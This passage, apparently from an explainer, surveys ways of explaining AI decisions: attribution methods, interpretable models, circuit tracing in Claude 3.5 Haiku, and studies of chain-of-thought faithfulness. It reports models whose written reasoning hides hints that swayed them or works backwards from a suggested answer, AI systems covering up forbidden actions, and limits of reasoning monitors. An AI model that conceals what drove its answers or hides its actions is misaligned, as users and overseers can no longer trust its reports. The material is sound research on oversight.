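A coin flip achieves this, with 50% for each. The proof works because the points depend partly on the model's outputs for the reference, which can be far from the applicant. Someone can keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change it elsewhere until a factor's points take any chosen value. The changed model needs only a few straight segments, which neural networks can easily represent.

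A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the summary had correctly indicated the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because the networks there had learned fairly simple patterns, but every method was close to guessing on images.

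They recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. The loan applicant's question takes three runs, one for each factor removed. Questions about many inputs at once take more runs. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 runs to find out whether small changes to ten inputs noticeably affect the output, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. That many runs is often practical for a lender's model. Running the model requires access to it, which lenders have but applicants usually don't.

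### Different summaries after retraining

All these tests use a single trained model, but lenders retrain their models. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when factors are correlated enough to stand in for each other, no ranking can do all three of the following: match the model it describes, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every factor in order. They checked the proof in the proof language Lean.

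If salary and bonus carry nearly the same information, training may produce one model that relies mainly on salary and another, equally accurate, that relies mainly on bonus. An accurate ranking would put salary first for one model and bonus first for the other, so retraining can change it. The only way to keep the ranking stable without contradicting either model is to call the two factors a tie.

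In 52 of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found at least one pair of correlated factors that swapped places more than 10% of the time across 20 retrained models. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, the main reason given to 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants depended on which of 25 similar models the lender used.

Five of the eight factors in the simulation were correlated kinds of income, and the most common swap was between salary and bonus, a swap that few applicants would find important. On 32,581 real loans from the company Lending Club, no pair was unstable, because one factor in each correlated pair clearly mattered more than the other.

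Changing the type of model can make a larger difference. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the models' top three factors differed by at least one. For some people in a census dataset, sex was among the top three factors for a simple statistical model but not for an ensemble of decision trees, so a fairness audit could flag one model and clear the other. In *Signal or noise?*, networks trained on the same electrocardiogram task from different random starts produced maps with an average correlation of only 0.52.

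Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. In the loan simulation, this gave every refused applicant a stable main reason. On a breast cancer dataset, two closely related measures of the size of cell nuclei still swapped ranks 30% of the time with 25 models. The average describes a group of models, so it may misdescribe the one that refused a particular applicant, unless the lender uses the whole group to make decisions.

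Even a faithful and stable summary is easy to misread as a list of causes. Suppose recorded incomes run high in December because of seasonal work. A model may learn to correct for this, and the month will appear in the summary even though December applicants repay as reliably as anyone else. Statisticians call such a factor a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give weight to suppressors. The summary correctly includes the month because the model uses it, but an applicant would gain nothing by waiting until January.

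### Using a model that needs no summary

The first lender could avoid all these problems by publishing its formula. An applicant who read it would see both routes to approval and know that the missed payment made no difference. Rudin recommends this for high-stakes decisions in general. *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), an earlier version of the essay discussed above, makes the case in detail.

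Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate on tables whose columns have clear meanings. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule model described earlier had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. In a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read its models, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out that benefit, so they can make interpretable models look worse than they are in practice.

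Readable models also help the person making the decision. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and judges are supposed to adjust for that themselves. A judge who can't see the formula may not know this, or how much to adjust. Rudin also reports that typing errors in COMPAS inputs appear to be common and sometimes affect bail decisions. A post hoc explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time doesn't solve these problems, because the reader can't tell which cases fall in the other 10%. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a completely opaque model.

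For data in tables, the disagreement is about how often Rudin is right. Two favourable cases don't establish a rule, and Rudin claims only that there is "often" no significant difference. The loan example shows that the accuracy of a short formula depends on how many combinations of factors matter. A plain weighted sum of the three factors can't reproduce the lender's scores and approves some people whom the lender would refuse. Adding one term for the combination of low income and high debt makes the formula exact, and it still fits on one line. A table with hundreds of important combinations would need a formula too long to read.

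The retraining studies give Rudin some indirect support by showing that many different models can predict about equally well. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that a readable model is among them. A lender can find out whether this is true for its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing their errors on loans not used to train either. If the readable model does about as well, the lender has little reason to accept the problems of post hoc summaries. If it does worse, the lender at least knows how much accuracy it would lose by using the readable model.

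Post hoc summaries can still help developers find crude errors. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable", printed on some of the images, instead of the medical content. Rudin writes that either an interpretable model or a post hoc explanation would have revealed this.

Rudin's proposal is much harder to apply to free text. The argument about accuracy applies to columns with clear meanings, such as age or number of prior offences, but a single word has no such fixed meaning. "Takes warfarin, not fluconazole" and "takes fluconazole, not warfarin" contain the same words, so a model that adds up points for each word must score them equally. Points for ordered pairs of words would help, but a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10 billion pairs, and many sentences depend on longer combinations. A system that answers medical questions must also write the answer,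 which requires far more knowledge than a short formula can hold.

Developers can sometimes turn text into a table first. The electrical grid project did this with repair crews' written reports, and its most accurate models used a small number of meaningful factors. A hospital could similarly have a language model fill in a form ("takes warfarin: yes") and a nurse check it, then apply a published rule to the answers. This works when the developer knows in advance which questions matter, which is harder for a general medical assistant because doctors can ask it about anything.

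Factor summaries have the same problems with language models as they do with tables. Caraker and colleagues trained five copies of a small language model to judge whether reviews were positive, and ranked the words by how much attention the model gave them. The words "not" and "bad" swapped places in the ranking 40% of the time. For the question about warfarin and fluconazole, the summary would probably put the two drug names at the top. The doctor already knows that they matter, and the list doesn't show how the model used them.

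## What researchers can trace inside a language model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside neural networks to find out how a model uses the words it is given. In March 2025, Anthropic published two linked papers on tracing part of how a language model produces a single output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

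### Features and the replacement model

The obvious parts of a network to study are its neurons, which each add up incoming numbers and apply a simple rule. Researchers long found them confusing. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

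Researchers look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that stand for concepts. The list of activations at one token defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A "Texas" feature is active when that point lies far enough along a particular direction.

To find features, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first one's neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest version had 30 million units, of which only 235 on average were active at any token. Training minimized the sum of two quantities:

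error in reproducing the neurons' output + λ × penalty for active units

A larger λ leaves fewer units active but makes the copy less accurate. Researchers include the penalty because rarely active units are easier to label. They read the passages that activate a unit most strongly and choose a label, such as "preeclampsia" or "number ending in 9".

Replacing the original neurons with these units produces the replacement model, a rough copy of the original. On a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original only 50% of the time, although the test left out prompts that were easy for the original. The reconstruction error was 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

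To study a single prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the copy differs from the original model. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output for that prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The researchers also take attention, the step that moves information between tokens, directly from the original and hold it fixed.

### Attribution graphs and interventions

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features influence each other and the next token. Each arrow has a weight:

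weight = activation of the source feature × strength of its connection to the target

When attention is held fixed, the weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 units to that feature's input.

Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". The graph also has a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut as well as this two-step route.

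Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, with a drop of about 20% in the share of behaviour explained. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group related features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change features in the original and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

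Ameisen and colleagues also ran this kind of test in bulk, switching off one feature at a time and measuring the effect on later ones. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. The tests in the case studies were coarse, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the layers where the change had the greatest effect.

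### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can give 95 as the answer to "36+59" without writing out any steps. The graph shows several parallel paths to the answer, rather than a memorized sum or the method children learn of adding the ones and carrying.

One path estimates the sum of 36 and 59. A feature for adding a number near 57 activates a second feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which activates a third for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Combining the paths gives 95, the only number ending in 5 within five of 92.

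When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, which was still about the right size but ended in 8, as 9 plus 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have produced 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

The pair feature for 6 and 9 is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one citation, the model predicted 1995 as the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count up from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998.

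The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic itself without such a guide.

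The explanation is correct arithmetic, and a reader could use it to check the answer, but it would mislead someone investigating an error. If the rough path were off by ten, the model might answer 85, and an investigator who believed the explanation would look for a forgotten carry. One sum can't show how often stated reasons are wrong. Measuring that takes behavioural tests on many questions.

Arithmetic is also unusually easy to study, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature was active. These plots exposed mistakes in their labels. From text examples alone, they had labelled the pair feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. Nobody can list every sentence that might activate a feature labelled "risk of bleeding", so a similar mistake there would be much harder to catch.

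### Tracing a medical answer

Lindsey and colleagues also tried the method on medical questions. In one, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The researchers asked the model to name one other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances and added that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

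Features for preeclampsia were active before the model wrote its answer, even though the question didn't mention the condition. The patient's symptoms activated these features, which in turn activated features for visual problems and protein in the urine. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which the model had also represented as possible diagnoses.

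Here the stated reason matched the trace on the main step but left out how much each finding counted. In the trace, pregnancy was by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. A doctor might want to know this because it suggests which facts would change the answer if they were wrong.

In a less clear case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also contributed to the answer, though the listed symptoms did little to activate them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

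The patients were invented, mostly with textbook symptoms. The paper contains no legal or credit example. Lindsey and colleagues caution that the work doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

### How much tracing covers, and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples the findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

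The corrections are another measure of what is missing. In one graph from the small test model, which Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt entirely through readable features. The other 39% came from corrections. In another test, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling. It refused, but they could not trace why, because almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction.

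Fixed attention causes a different failure. The model was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered B. The graph attributes this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Only further investigation found three other features that appear to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these played a crucial role. The same problem could easily arise with the warfarin question, where a graph might show that information moved from "warfarin" to "fluconazole" but not why the model connected them.

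Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, though these can be essential to an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless something suppresses them. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress them. When asked about the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin", the model normally declines to answer, but researchers could make it reply that Batkin plays chess by artificially activating the "known answer" features. The model can also invent an answer without this intervention when a name is familiar but it has little other information about the person. Researchers explaining such an answer have to find out why a particular feature was inactive, and there are tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

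Tracing takes a lot of work even when the method succeeds. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Anthropic's summary gives a figure of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. A graph normally explains one output token, so at one to two hours each, tracing every token of a 300-token answer would take 300 to 600 hours. Many tokens, such as "the", wouldn't be worth tracing, but tracing the answer to a doctor's question would still take far longer than a consultation.

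Tracing also requires the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for models whose parameters are public. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe several groups' versions, which support small models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. A hospital that buys access to a closed model can't run these tools on it.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

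Researchers built the replacement model because they thought neurons were too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the classic evidence. For example, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review.

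Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools and newer models. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

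In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a November 2026 paper from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result by examining both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promoted the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

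If this holds up, researchers may be able to skip the replacement model and its corrections, which would remove a large source of error. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts.

The number of neurons that someone tracing an answer has to deal with also grows with the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

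Other researchers doubt that Cammarata's essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure doesn't directly conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could name the main job of nearly every neuron and still not know how they jointly produced a particular sentence.

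### Descriptions in words, and how researchers check them

Networks can have millions of neurons or features, too many for people to label, so researchers have language models write the labels. These labels for parts of the network can be plausible but unfaithful, just like explanations of whole answers. For example, an existing automated description of when the "John" neuron is active omits John.

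Researchers can test a description of a neuron by using it to predict when the neuron will activate. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use several such tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Detection checks whether the description is enough to pick out the text that activates the neuron. Simulation compares predicted activations with real ones, and input synthesis uses the description to create new text that should activate the neuron. They conclude that short descriptions can predict when neurons are active. These tests can't establish how the neuron affects the output; that requires interventions or a method like Shone and Dunlap's.

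Other tools put a model's activity at a given moment into words. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how activity at an intermediate layer tends to affect the model's later words, and lists the words it favours most. For the question about Dallas, a good reading would include "Texas" before the model answers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the original lens averaged over many positions in text, some of them very noisy. Their improved version mostly discards the noisy positions and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably. The need for such a filter is a reason for caution, because a spurious word can look as meaningful to a user as a real one.

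### Complete understanding or useful parts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an April 2025 essay that people are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand their own AI systems. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes him as calling this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". At the time, Anthropic's interpretability team was pursuing the most ambitious remedy, a full account of how a network's parts interact to produce its behaviour.

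By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had dropped that approach as its main strategy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to choosing specific safety problems and measuring whether its work helped to solve them. A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change. It now concentrates on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

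Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. This suggests that two leading teams expect more from partial methods in the next few years, but it doesn't imply that complete understanding is impossible. Anthropic's team made the change with better tools than it had in 2025.

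Cammarata's work is the main reason to think the retreat came too early. Readable neurons would make it much easier to name the parts, which is the first stage of a complete account. The 2025 graphs grew too large to follow at the later stages, tracing the connections and checking the result across many inputs. Cammarata's percentages don't measure progress on those stages.

Even partial insight can be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. A medical system might monitor the "known answer" features and warn the doctor when the model seems to recognize a drug's name but little else about it. Lindsey and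 colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't report how often such a warning would be right, so someone would have to test that.

### What a complete trace would give a user

A complete and correct trace of the warfarin answer, if researchers ever produced one, would be enormous. In the open model that Tigges and colleagues examined, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer at each token raised the prediction error by just 2.9%. At that rate, a 40-layer model would use 12,800 neurons per token. A trace of a 300-token answer would then include nearly four million neuron activations, not counting the connections between them.

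Someone would have to choose what to keep for the doctor, and the proofs discussed earlier suggest that a short version will usually lose something. Lindsey and colleagues make such choices in their diagrams, which they describe as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They leave out features they consider boring, such as those that only indicate that a question is about mathematics. In a medical answer, a feature that a researcher finds boring could be the one that a patient would object to.

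The doctor would also still have to judge whether the answer is medically sound. Even a perfect trace of a wrong answer can show how the model went wrong only to someone who knows, or can find out, that the answer is wrong.

Researchers can test a summary based on a trace by intervention, an advantage it has over most explanations, including those the model writes itself. If the summary attributes the bleeding warning to the liver enzyme, suppressing the enzyme features should weaken the warning.

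## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons match what moved its answer

Tracing a model's computation takes hours and requires the model's parameters, so most users have only the model's own account of how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match what researchers traced inside it, but that is a single example. To measure how often stated reasons leave out something important, researchers add a known influence to the question and check whether the model mentions it.

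### The hint test

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option C, a wrong answer. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasons mention the hint.

Here is a made-up tally for 200 questions with four options each:

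| Result after adding the hint | Questions |
|---|---|
| Same answer as before | 130 |
| Switched to an option that the hint didn't suggest | 10 |
| Switched to the hinted option and mentioned the hint | 15 |
| Switched to the hinted option without mentioning the hint | 45 |

The model switched to the hinted option 60 times and mentioned the hint in 15 of those cases, so its faithfulness rate is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. The other 140 questions don't count, because there is no sign that the hint moved the answer.

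Some switches happen by chance, since models can give different answers when asked the same question twice. In the tally, 10 answers moved to the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one, or about five each. About five of the 60 switches to the hinted option may therefore also be chance, and these would count as unfaithful even though the hint didn't cause them. Leaving them out raises the rate to 15 ÷ 55, or 27%.

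The test also covers only the influence the researchers planted. Even if a model's explanations mentioned every hint, they could still be wrong about the rest of its reasoning.

The method goes back to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, the right answer to every example question in the prompt was in the same position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position for the new question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

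In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on two models that write a long reasoning trace before they reply. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

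Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers could examine the model's internal computation. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine of 0.8 and a final answer of 4. Internally, it had started from 4 and worked backwards to a cosine that would produce it. Someone reading the derivation would have taken it for independent support for the suggested answer.

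### Twelve open models

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. They answered 498 questions, 300 from a set covering 57 academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science. Each question appeared once without a hint and six times with different hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One kind of hint only reordered the options and rarely changed the answer. The other five, which added text, changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each reasoning trace included an acknowledgment that the model had relied on the hint.

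Overall, 69.7% did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this range. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The kind of hint affected how often it was acknowledged about as much as the model did. The models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited a professor. The rate was 35.5% when the hint claimed that the model itself had given that answer in an earlier conversation. The hints acknowledged less often are also the more realistic ones. A doctor could easily mention in a question that a colleague suspects pneumonia, and the model might then argue for pneumonia without saying that the colleague's opinion had swayed it.

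DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young's suggested explanations are that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge may have accepted looser acknowledgements.

### How researchers classify mentions

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways to see how much the judge matters. A search for telltale phrases gave a rate of 74.4%. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases where the search found no match. Claude Sonnet 4's judgements gave the 69.7% reported above.

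| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer key obtained without authorization | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap between the two methods is largest in the professor cases. Suppose a trace mentions that a professor favours C, then gives medical grounds for C. The phrase search counts this trace as faithful because it mentions the professor. A stricter judge counts it as faithful only if it presents the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, and may decide that it doesn't. In 883 of the 2,034 professor cases, the phrase search classified the trace as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened in two cases.

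The choice of method can also change which model ranks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first by the phrase search and panel but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgements, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rose from ninth to third. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was first or second by all three methods, and Seed-1.6-Flash was always last.

Rates from studies that classify mentions differently therefore can't be compared. DeepSeek-R1's 39% in 2025 and 74.8% in 2026 don't show that it became more likely to disclose its reasons, and the second method would have given it 94.8%. Studies also differ in which questions they use and count. *CRoS* (2026), for example, uses open-ended questions, which make it harder to reach the hinted answer by chance, and counts only questions the model answered correctly without the hint. Acknowledgment rates also depend on whether the hint helps. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles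 in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models got between 86% and 92% right. When the prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, they chose it 74%, 80% and 85% of the time, respectively. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, while those of the other two almost never did. These mention rates cover all the questions with a wrong hint, so they differ from rates that count only the cases where the model followed the hint.

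The position trick from 2023 hardly worked on these newer models, which wrongly picked the favoured position 1–2% of the time. Evidently, a model can stop responding to one kind of influence and still follow another that its stated reasons omit.

Afolabi and colleagues also took each step in a model's explanation, blanked out the matching information in the question and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The other steps may still be true, because an exam question often contains several findings that point to the same diagnosis, and the model may not need all of them. But a doctor can't assume that every finding in the explanation influenced the answer.

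Researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning is a real account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning. It classified 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI as making this assumption and relying on it for their main claims.

### Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A reasoning trace reads as if the model reaches its conclusion at the end. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, checked this by cutting traces off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. They used three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems, and kept only traces in which the written reasoning had clearly made a difference.

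The final answer usually appeared abruptly, often after a single sentence, and then stayed the same. On average, this happened nearer the middle of the trace than the end. Gemma-4-26B's answer often settled after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43–68%. The rest of the trace often included sentences in which the model appeared to doubt or recheck its answer.

A genuine check that finds no mistake would also leave the answer unchanged, so cutting the trace short can't prove that the model wasn't really checking. A second experiment with gpt-oss-20b gives better evidence. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in the part of the trace after the answer had settled, the model still gave the same answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they altered 20% of the numbers in the earlier part. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 72% and 27%. The later text therefore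 had some influence on the answer, but much less than the earlier text, so users shouldn't treat "let me double-check" in a trace as a second opinion.

The earlier part often did contain real work. In many traces, gpt-oss-20b first held a different answer with high confidence and then revised it.

### Traces that are informative but incomplete

Several researchers think that hint tests make stated reasons look worse than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that many traces that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness. Letting models generate more text raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. The paper also found that a hint can change the answer through the written reasoning without appearing in it. For example, a professor's opinion might make the model weigh each symptom slightly more in favour of C. The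 trace would then be incomplete, but its steps would still be part of how the model reached C.

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a related argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, which compares a reasoning trace to a scratchpad. A model can use an easy hint, like those in Anthropic's tests, without writing anything about it. If it has to work the hint out, it needs the scratchpad, so the work should appear there.

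METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, adding a clue to the answer in each prompt. Some clues were puzzles, such as an email containing a riddle about a donkey eating pasta and a note that the answer was the riddle's solution plus 4. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out steps. It found only three in which the trace plausibly left out both the clue and the steps of working it out.

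This standard is looser than the hint test's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the trace describes a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace gives a false source for the calculation but shows every step, so it passes METR's relaxed standard. Under the strict standard, which requires the trace to disclose that the model used the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with hard clues. METR also needed an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues at all, which may have made them more likely to disclose that use.

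Tests with planted errors support METR's point about difficulty. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in a correct trace from the small model Gemma-2-9B and made the model continue from there. On school mathematics, only 3.9% of the errors led to a wrong final answer, because the model usually carried on as if the error weren't there. The figure was 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between these sets, but when the only errors were changed numbers, the rate still reached 64.5% on hard arithmetic. The pattern was weaker in a model trained specifically to reason, where fewer errors led to a wrong final answer.

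Even on a hard problem, a model's written reasoning may omit something that affects its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave small open models patient records and asked for one of ten thyroid diagnoses. They kept cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. They then compared its accuracy with and without one item in the record, such as the patient's sex.

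Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% of the time without it. Then at least 10 of every 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on the patient's sex being in the record. In the cases where sex clearly affected Qwen3-8B's accuracy, this minimum share averaged 19%. For an item called "query on thyroxine", it was 24%. The reasoning traces almost never used either item to reach an answer, although they sometimes repeated it when listing the patient's details.

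Bürger and colleagues took reasoning traces written without the patient's sex and added the patient's sex to the record only at the point where the answer had settled. This reproduced only about 7% of its full effect for one of the diagnoses and about 14% for the thyroxine item. Most of the influence therefore ran through the written reasoning, which didn't mention the patient's sex.

These results don't contradict METR's, because models had to work out METR's hard clues in separate steps. The patient's sex may have slightly biased many steps that were mainly about something else. Bürger and colleagues hypothesize that a trace will reliably reveal an influence if the model has to spend enough consecutive steps mainly on it.

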